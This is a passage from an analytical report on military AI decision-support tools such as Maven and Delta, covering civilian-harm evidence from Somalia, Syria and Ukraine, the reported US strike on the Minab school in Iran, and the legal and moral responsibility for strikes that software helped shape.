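Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise in deaths.

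Most of the additional civilian deaths came from an increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 reflect more strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. About 9 of the earlier strikes and at least 31 of the later ones reportedly harmed civilians, and with numbers this small, chance alone could explain the rise in deaths per strike.

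US policy in Somalia had also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), that removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians, though the White House would not confirm it. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

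The yearly totals suggest that these changes mattered more than Maven did. The research group New America counted 13 US strikes and ground raids in 2016, 38 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 55 by October 2019 (Defense One, 2019). The sharpest rise came in 2017, when Maven was present for at most the last month. Shabibi's "before" period also combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones.

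Casualty counts in Somalia are disputed. In 2019 US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. Amnesty International alleged the same day that five of them had killed 14, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. An undated tally on Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 confirmed or credibly reported civilian deaths, while the US military admitted five. Airwars depends heavily on local reports, so better reporting after 2017 could also have raised its later figures.

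People can misidentify targets without any help from software, and Maven might have prevented or repeated such errors. On 1 April 2018, a US drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that a special operations task force had watched live video of everyone who got into their pickup and had mistaken the woman and child for one adult man. Maven had reached Somalia four months earlier, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so this strike can't count as evidence for or against Maven.

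### A comparison that could isolate the software

The Pentagon could learn much more from its own records by comparing drone feeds that Maven scanned with feeds it did not, before and after December 2017. The same change of rules would have affected both groups. Suppose that 14 per cent of strikes in each group harmed civilians beforehand, and that the share then rose to 20 per cent without Maven and 17 per cent with it. Factors common to both groups would account for a rise of six points, and Maven would have reduced the share by three points, even though harm rose where Maven was used. If the share with Maven had risen to 23 per cent, the software would have added three points.

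Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If commanders gave Maven to crews watching crowded towns, analysts would mistake the added danger of strikes in those towns for an effect of the software. Assigning Maven to drone shifts at random would remove that problem. Analysts would also have to compare the number of strikes, since software that made each strike slightly safer could still cause more deaths by making many more strikes possible.

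Airwars did not know which strikes used AI, so it could not compare civilian harm from those strikes with harm from others. Its data therefore could not have shown a benefit even if there had been one, which makes "no evidence that harm fell" a weaker finding than it sounds. Claims of a benefit also need such a comparison, including Palantir's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians.

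The Somali case is weak evidence about today's Maven. According to Manson's book, the first algorithms were less than 30 per cent accurate, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the algorithms on drone footage recorded there.

### Barisha

The software's role is clearer in one attack in Syria. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. According to Shabibi, whose account of Maven's role comes from Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

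A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Helicopters hit their vehicle, killing both friends and blowing off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat is right, the algorithm performed its only task, finding a real vehicle, and the outcome was still terrible. It couldn't show who was inside or whether they threatened the raid. The commander may have had other information, and a vehicle approaching such a raid at night would worry anyone. But if Maven had also missed the vehicle, the three men might have driven home. A better detector can therefore lead to worse decisions when people have no equally good way to identify what it finds.

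### Delta in Ukraine

Delta is the Ukrainian military's shared digital map. Kahn and colleagues list it with two other Ukrainian systems, GisArta and Kropyva, as software that combines data from battlefield sensors and offers recommendations. Both small units and headquarters can use Delta because it runs on ordinary computers, tablets and phones. If a drone crew marks a gun in a line of trees, a mortar team a few kilometres away can see the mark without waiting for the report to go up to a brigade and back down.

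Sharing reports directly could prevent some of what went wrong in Uruzgan, where people passed on conclusions without their doubts. But a symbol on a map may not show doubt either. A crew that is 60 per cent sure it has seen a gun may place the same symbol as a crew that is certain, and the symbol may still be there an hour after the gun has moved. The mortar team needs to know who made the report, when, and from what evidence.

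Kahn and colleagues mention Delta only as an example and do not measure its effects. Speed would be the easiest to measure, by comparing the time from sighting to firing in units with Delta and in similar units that rely on radio. Measuring accuracy would require checking what was at each marked position, which drone video often makes possible. Delta's effect on losses would be the hardest to measure, because losses also depend on ammunition, drones, terrain and what the Russians do. The best units may also get new software first. Comparing units in the same sector that started using Delta at different times would help more than national totals of casualties or destroyed targets.

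Delta may well improve decisions about military equipment in open country, as Link 16 did for fighter pilots, because a drone crew can often see within minutes whether a shell hit a gun. This is a prediction from the Link 16 case, and it applies less well to a building whose occupants nobody can see.

### Better data and more strikes

The number of civilians killed equals the number of strikes multiplied by the average civilian deaths per strike. Software that finds targets faster tends to increase the number of strikes, and it can reduce deaths per strike only if people use the data to avoid mistakes and reject attacks that would endanger civilians. In Somalia, strikes rose to 2.4 times their earlier number, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep total deaths the same. The Israeli military could therefore be right that its tools made individual strikes more accurate,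 and its critics could also be right that the tools increased the death toll.

In both Gaza and Somalia, commanders became able to find more targets in the same period that they relaxed the rules for attacking them. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, of 884 operations by the US and its coalition partners in four countries. The investigation linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm they may accept. But it used Airwars' data, so it doesn't independently confirm the Somali figures, and the link is only a correlation.

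The investigation also found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for protecting civilians, explained that a target may be easier to find at home at night, but his children and other relatives may be there too. Better data about where he sleeps will protect them only if the commander uses it to choose another time or place.

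## How did the US strike on the school at Minab happen?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials have since described how the school became a target. Their accounts let readers trace a single target through the people and software that handled it, which isn't possible with the evidence from Gaza.

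### Where the account comes from

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by early December. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry and gave it to an Air Force general from outside his command, whose findings reached Central Command in April. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, while the Senate's draft seeks to compel its release. Democrats will be able to open their own investigations when they take control of Congress in January, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump denies reported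 plan to sack ‘bad ass’ Hegseth as defense secretary*.

The public account therefore rests mainly on a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which cites more than two dozen anonymous current and former US officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* and The Free Press Journal report it at length. Bloomberg had published part of the story in June, in an article that also ran as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), and CNN added more in July. The reports mostly agree, but the same few officials may have spoken to several newsrooms. Officials who fear being held responsible also have reason to blame a database, a program or another office.

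A full intelligence review could have tested their account. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts almost always conduct one soon after such a strike, but commanders had not ordered one by early July, according to CNN's sources, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an agency assessment undercut President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

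### The sequence of tasks

The table follows Bloomberg's account, except for the warnings in the fourth row, which CNN reported.

| Task | Who held it | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the site's record up to date | Defense Intelligence Agency | The targeting database still listed a military facility |
| Notice changes at the site | Intelligence analysts | One recorded them in 2019, in a tool with no link to that database |
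| Set the pace of the assault | The Trump administration | Its order left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets |
| Decide whether to recheck old intelligence | Senior commanders | They passed over repeated warnings |
| Combine the data and rank the targets | Central Command staff, using Maven | The site came out as a recommended target for the first day |
| Review the target | Analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers and lawyers | They remained highly confident that it was military |
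| Assess the danger to civilians | Central Command's civilian-harm team | Nobody from the team looked at the site |
| Approve and launch | Commanders and weapons crews | Two missiles hit the school |

### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite wing of Iran's military. Commercial satellite images show that the walls and entrances separating it from the base were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

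The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool, but planners draw targets from a separate database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody changed its MIDB entry. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found MIDB "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years behind schedule. Pentagon doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, so the uncorrected entry that made the school eligible for attack probably also kept it off the no-strike list.

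The New York Times reported that planners had used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. That age is hard to reconcile with a commercial image that had already shown the football pitch by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the planners' images were older than reported, or they showed signs of a school that nobody recognised. If the images were older, the planners needed new ones. If the signs were visible, a closer look might have been enough. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers who never compared old and current images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

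### A thousand targets in a few days

The administration wanted an opening strike that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. IRGC naval sites ranked high as targets because the IRGC navy defends the Strait of Hormuz and at times disrupts it. According to The New Indian Express, talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, which left less time to approve targets. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

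Thoroughly updating so many records in a few days was impossible. When the Pentagon set out in 2017 to refresh several thousand old targets in North Korea, the critical ones alone took more than a year. A quick check would have been much faster. If an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare each target with a recent image and a public map, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 people. The half hour is a guess, but the estimate suggests there was time for a brief look at every site, even on this schedule.

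No Iranian attack forced the schedule on the planners. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as rushing in the middle of a fight, especially in a war the attacker chose to start.

CNN's three sources said that commanders had heard repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence on Iranian targets but had disregarded them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports their view that this directly contributed to the strike. Unlike the 2019 remark about Minab, which never reached the commanders, these later warnings apparently concerned the age of the intelligence in general. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that some of their records might be wrong, even if they didn't know which ones.

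The military also had fewer people to look for civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme they worked for, which began in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. One person could not have examined 1,000 sites in a few days, and ten would have struggled. But the team would have started by checking who was in the building, not whether it matched its military label, so it would have had a better chance than most of finding the school.

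### Many reviewers, one source

Several kinds of specialist worked on the target before the launch, and Pentagon investigators found that confidence in it stayed high throughout. But their approvals were probably far from independent. If an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander all accept the same database entry, their agreement provides little further evidence that the entry is right.

Doctrine provides for a separate, optional test of the intelligence, called target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command did vet targets before the war. Either the school was not vetted, or the vetting failed to identify it as a school.

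### Maven and Palantir's reply

Staff put the site into Maven with its old classification. The software's contribution after that is less certain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons across the campaign. But The New York Times (2026) had reported in March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused this error. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also treats the role of AI in the strike as unsettled. Bloomberg later reported that the site was in Maven and on the program's list of recommendations, though "recommended" could mean only that the program ranked sites people had already proposed.

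Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, and it remains unclear why. An officer who believed this would take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. If Maven made no such check, it would give no warning whether the record was sound or not, so the absence of one was not evidence either way. Skitka's students made a similar error of omission when their computer aid failed to announce an event. Their aid was supposed to announce those events, however, whereas some officers may have been relying on a function Maven did not have.

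Palantir told Bloomberg, in a reply that NDTV quotes, that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' ideas of what such software does often differ from what the contract says.

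The first part of Palantir's reply probably describes its contract correctly, but an officer using Maven is unlikely to have read the contract. That part also leaves open whether anyone told users plainly that Maven did not check the age of a record. Outsiders can't test the second part while the Pentagon keeps its findings secret. Even if Maven worked as designed, it could have misled users who misunderstood the design.

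After the strike, Palantir reportedly added tools that "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests the company considers such a check feasible, though it isn't an admission of fault. The tools' value depends on how many outdated records they catch, how many sound ones they flag by mistake, and which systems they can read. A tool limited to MIDB would not have found the analyst's remark. Now that Maven performs some checks, users may also be more likely to trust a target it hasn't flagged.

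### The UN mission's findings and the US response

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, set up in 2022, published its report on 17 September. Antiwar.com's *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes a passage in which the mission says it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects.

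The mission concluded that the US had aimed at the school building, ruling out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base next door. It described recklessness rather than an intent to kill schoolchildren, saying that the US had aimed at the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

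This seems to conflict with the Pentagon investigators' finding that staff were confident in the target. CNN's report suggests that both could be true, because reviewers may have trusted the record while senior commanders knew many records were old.

The accounts differ more on why the US chose the target. According to the same Straits Times article, the mission said the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials cited by Bloomberg attributed the choice to the old classification. Both factors could have contributed, and a new report of a commander there would have seemed to confirm the outdated classification. The Pentagon's report may settle this if it is published.

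The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither response addressed the evidence about the school. Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was responsible, said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The UN report is not binding, but prosecutors could eventually use it in international courts.

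### What would have happened without the software?

The database had been wrong for years before anyone loaded the site into Maven. Staff working from spreadsheets would have used the same entry, and earlier reviews, done without any wartime rush, had left it unchanged. The site would therefore probably have been on a target list even without Maven.

The school might not have been hit on the first morning. If the staff could have prepared only 400 targets by hand, some sites would have had to wait, although a naval facility near the strait might still have been among the 400. A missile the next day would still have destroyed the school, but probably with few or no children inside. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. A Minab resident in contact with people who knew of the attack said that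 staff started calling parents at about 10, and the provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45.

So the software may have affected the death toll without causing the original mistake. The size of its effect depends on whether it made the pace of the opening strikes possible, which Manson has questioned, and whether people would have checked for old records themselves if they had not expected Maven to catch them. Perhaps some would have, but the commanders who passed over the warnings were already short of time.

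Different software might have prevented the strike by automatically comparing each target with public maps and flagging the school for a person to examine, even if nobody had found the 2019 remark. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hope for such a check, and the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June, four months after the strike.

### Who was supposed to check?

Under US doctrine, commanders are responsible for the decision to strike and must distinguish military from civilian sites. But this responsibility did not ensure that anyone checked how old the intelligence behind the strike was. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

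The Defense Intelligence Agency is the most obvious candidate for that task because it maintains the database. But keeping thousands of entries reasonably current is a different job from confirming, in the last days before a war, that one of them is safe to act on. Target vetting or a civilian-harm review could have done the second job, but neither was mandatory. Palantir says it was not responsible for finding flaws in the intelligence, though some users of its Maven software thought Maven did this.

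The published accounts don't identify anyone who had to confirm that the Minab entry was current before the site could go on the list. The analyst's remark had been in a government system for about seven years by then, but no step in the process required anyone to look for it.

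## Who is responsible for a decision that a machine has shaped?

Responsibility for a strike like the one at Minab can be legal, moral or organisational. Legal responsibility concerns whom a court could convict or order to pay, moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and organisational responsibility concerns whose job it was to prevent the mistake. A person can bear more of one kind than another. If a headquarters never assigns anyone to check the age of its records, nobody has failed at that job, but the commander may still have broken the law by attacking without a check. An analyst may lose her post over an error for which she deserves little blame.

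Responsibility is harder to assign to individuals than to states. A state can be legally responsible even when no individual is. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, makes a state responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that new technology doesn't change this, because a commander still has to authorise the use of a weapon.

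### What the law requires before an attack

The text of the treaty is in ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (the ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross). Article 57 gives several duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers the staff who build a target list as well as the commander who approves it. They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
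- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The treaty also requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a building normally used by civilians, such as a school, isn't being used for military purposes.

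The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol. But the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed, according to Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*.

States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf concludes that a check is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Suppose it takes ten minutes to compare each of 60 buildings with a second source. One officer would need ten hours, but a team of ten could finish in an hour. If nothing forces an attack before morning, a commander could hardly call the check infeasible. If rockets are already coming from one of the buildings, she could lawfully do less to verify that building.

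*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes a shortage of time that the situation imposes from one that a military creates for itself. A missile's flight time can cause the first kind, and an order to approve targets as fast as software can produce them can cause the second. Article 57 doesn't specify whether a commander may use a self-made shortage as an excuse. She probably shouldn't be able to, because otherwise an army could weaken its duty to verify by setting itself a tighter schedule.

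Wolf also argues that the duty applies well before an officer sees a name on a screen. Using the reported design of Lavender as an illustration, he divides the work into stages:

1. Lawyers and commanders decide which groups are lawful targets.
2. Someone chooses how to sort people into targets and others: by hand, by software or by both.
3. Someone chooses the features that will mark a person as a target.
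4. The software proposes people, and an operator accepts or rejects them.
5. Another search identifies and locates each accepted person for attack.

A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian. Careful classification does not prevent this if the search in the last stage follows the wrong man's phone. Wolf's reasoning is persuasive because a duty that covered only the operator's check would let a state make bad choices at every earlier stage and then blame the operator.

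### Relying on an analysis that nobody can inspect

Article 57 doesn't require a commander to understand how a program works. She already relies on informants whose names she doesn't know and analysts whose hunches she can't examine. She can verify a target without that understanding by ordering new imagery, consulting a source the program didn't use, or asking how often the program has been wrong about similar buildings.

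In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out its observations on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. It accepts that software can inform an attack, but says that people must make the legal determinations and can't transfer responsibility for them to a machine. Relying on one system's output alone to decide that something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law. The ICRC also wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output. That may be difficult with a learned model, so checking the output against an independent source is probably the more dependable safeguard.

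Holland Michel also notes that a system may combine several steps that different people used to carry out, leaving the user to decide only whether to trust the result. Suppose a program recommends hitting a house with a particular battery. The recommendation assumes that the house is a command post, that few civilians are inside and that the weapon won't destroy the clinic next door. The law requires a judgement on each of these points, but the officer can only accept or reject the recommendation as a whole.

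A confidence score doesn't settle the matter either. In one ICRC example, a system reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends artillery. If the figure is accurate, about 15 in every 100 such vehicles are something else, and the Protocol gives no percentage at which doubt begins. The commander also needs test results to know whether the figure is accurate.

Checking software's output can use up the time that the software saves. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about nuclear early warning, where a missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch. If software detected a launch two minutes sooner but staff needed five more minutes to confirm its warning, leaders would have three minutes less to decide.

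The same paper goes further on Gaza, arguing that Israel broke the law if Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, as Abraham's sources said, because Israel then accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack. But any large bombing campaign is almost certain to include some mistakes, even if people choose every target. A known error rate is more damning when a commander could have reduced it with a quick check and chose not to. The reported 20-second reviews would therefore be stronger evidence of a breach than the 10 per cent figure alone.

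### What a commander should have known

A commander can also be responsible for what her subordinates do. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, she is responsible for a subordinate's breach if she knew, or had information that should have enabled her to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and she did not take all feasible measures within her power to stop or punish it. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, the test for a military commander is instead whether she knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known".

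The tests could give different results for a commander who relies on software. If an audit on her desk shows that the program misreads local slang, she has the relevant information and could fail both tests. If she never asked for an audit, she may not have had that information, but a court applying the Rome Statute's test could still find that she should have known. That test therefore gives commanders less reason to avoid bad news.

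Both tests require a subordinate to have done something wrong, which is a problem when the error comes from a program. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so an analyst who sincerely believed a false label has probably not committed it. Coco considers automation bias crucial to judging an operator's criminal responsibility, because it can lead someone to overlook contrary evidence without meaning any harm. If the analyst committed no crime, the commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent one.

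*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" of the commander. This would make it harder for commanders to blame the software, but the comparison is strained because a program can't intend a crime, obey the law out of fear of punishment or report an unlawful order. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) treats a relationship between superior and subordinate as one of the elements of command responsibility, and courts would have to stretch that element to include software.

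With decision support, there may be a simpler way to hold a commander responsible. Article 86 refers to a "breach", and failing to verify a target is a breach of Article 57. A commander who knows that her staff approve target lists without checking them therefore knows about a breach, even if nobody on the staff wants to hurt civilians. Her punishment might be disciplinary rather than criminal. She also has her own duty to verify, which she can violate even if no subordinate does anything wrong.

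### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions for being held responsible, although a machine contributed to it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so its makers and users can't always predict or control it.
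3. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
4. Therefore, some harms caused by learning machines are nobody's responsibility.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, the commander doesn't control its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow also argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

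The first premise is too strong if it requires people to predict each particular mistake. A driver who knows her brakes are failing is responsible for the crash, even if she couldn't have predicted where it would happen. Similarly, a commander who knows that one in ten of a system's recommendations is wrong knows enough to be responsible for acting on them unchecked. That leaves a smaller gap, limited to cases where everyone took reasonable care and the system still failed in a way nobody could have expected.

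The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that gaps in accountability are nothing new. When a soldier kills a civilian by honest mistake, nobody has committed a war crime, so in his view machines are a concern only if they widen the gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, agrees that a gap already exists but denies that this is a reason to accept it.

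The result of Heller's test also depends on whether one measures the gap per strike or in total. Suppose that, with or without software, one strike in 100 is an honest mistake for which nobody is to blame. An army that makes 100 strikes a month will make one such mistake, while an army whose software lets it make 1,000 will make ten. The rate is the same, but the second army leaves ten times as many families with nobody to hold responsible.

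### Does a human decision close the gap?

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about machines that act on their own. A decision-support system leaves the decision to a person, so it may seem that no responsibility gap can arise. On this view, the software's output is just more evidence, like an informant's report, and the person who acts on it is responsible for the decision.

The usual view is that a person who signs off on a decision is fully responsible for it only if they also had adequate knowledge and a real chance to refuse. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on reports from Gaza to argue that AI decision-support systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They reject the idea that these systems merely assist.

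Amoroso and colleagues describe how this could happen without any formal loss of authority. One anonymous Israeli source told +972 Magazine that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated. An officer in that position can press "reject", but she may miss a promotion for doing so. People will blame her personally if she overrides the software and is wrong, whereas she can blame the software if she follows its advice and it is wrong.

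The reply weakens the case for blaming the officer, but other people may still be to blame. Somebody set the quota, bought the system without adequate tests, or decided that 20 seconds was long enough. If those people understood what they were doing, they are responsible for the conditions in which she worked. Decision support is therefore more likely to move responsibility up the chain of command than to remove it. It is still possible that nobody is responsible when many people each make a small and reasonable contribution to a bad result.

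### Moral crumple zones

The human operator of an automated system can also be wrongly blamed for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors had iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that the emphasis on those errors drew attention away from how automation had shaped their task and left them to take over suddenly.

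An officer who approves a long list at speed is in a similar position. Her name is on the approval, so she is easier to find than the engineer who set a threshold two years earlier. Amoroso and colleagues say the proper roles of a human in a weapon system include catching failures, attracting accountability and exercising moral agency. Elish's idea shows why these roles need to go together, since a person who attracts the accountability but can't catch failures is a crumple zone.

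### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for distinguishing real control from the appearance of it. They apply these conditions to the whole arrangement of people and machines, not just to the person at the controls.

- **Tracking:** the arrangement responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
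- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Suppose a major receives a list of 60 buildings at 2 a.m. and has to approve it by 4 a.m., which gives her two minutes for each. Her screen shows an address, an image, a score and the buttons "approve" and "reject". It doesn't show the sources or their dates.

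One can test for tracking by asking what would change the result. If one of the buildings had become a clinic last year, that would be a strong moral reason not to bomb it. But if the program reads only older records and the image looks the same, the building stays on the list and she approves it, so the arrangement fails to track that reason. It might still track others. If the program removes every building within 200 metres of a registered mosque, it tracks the reason to protect mosques. Tracking is therefore a matter of degree, and the two philosophers give no figure for how much is enough.

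The outcome can't be traced to the major because she doesn't understand how the program produces its scores, even though she knows that people will hold her responsible. It could still be traced to someone else, such as a colonel who read the test results, learned that the program misjudged one building in eight, and chose the score at which a building joins the list. He would understand both the system and his own part in it. If the company kept the test results to itself and the colonel picked a round number, no single person may have had both the knowledge and the authority, in which case tracing fails.

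Both tests show only whether people control the outcome, so a strike can pass them and still be unlawful or unwise. A commander could understand a system perfectly, accept responsibility for it and still misjudge a target's value.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that control is the wrong standard for machines with more autonomy. They prefer mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and leaves them to work out how. Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a scheme in which people give a machine directives in advance, much as patients do for their medical care.

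They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and tells the vehicle to contact her with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to contact her, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without her approval. She approves the decision when she hears about it.

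If the soldier in the story had died on the detour, it would have been hard to say who was responsible. The commander could have said that she hadn't approved the detour, and the designers could have said that the vehicle had followed her intent. Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of an accountability gap, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a system. But there may be no one person in that chain who had both the knowledge and the authority that tracing requires. They also want accountability at the level of the whole unit, which could make it harder to identify a responsible individual.

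The proposal was designed for robots that act, so it only partly fits decision support, where a system may recommend targets but has no delegated authority to attack them. A commander could still usefully set the system's limits in advance, such as how old the records it uses may be, and would then be clearly responsible for those limits.

### Which rules reach decision support?

Most of the specific rules deal with weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. It could also cover a weapon's own software for suggesting targets, but a separate platform such as Maven is not a weapon system.

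In his AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addresses decision support mainly to speed up its adoption. One of the memorandum's priority projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. Hegseth also tells officials to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts. These terms leave suppliers less room to impose their own restrictions, so more depends on the law of war and the military's own checks.

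The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision support. It is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree that systems should have auditable data and methods, well-defined uses and thorough testing, and that training should help users avoid automation bias.

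A group of government experts at the United Nations has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons for years and is due to report to a treaty conference in late 2026. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its mandate doesn't cover software that only advises. In December 2024, the General Assembly opened a separate discussion with a resolution on military AI, which asked for a report on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons.

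| Rule or process | Legal force | Reaches decision support? |
|---|---|---|
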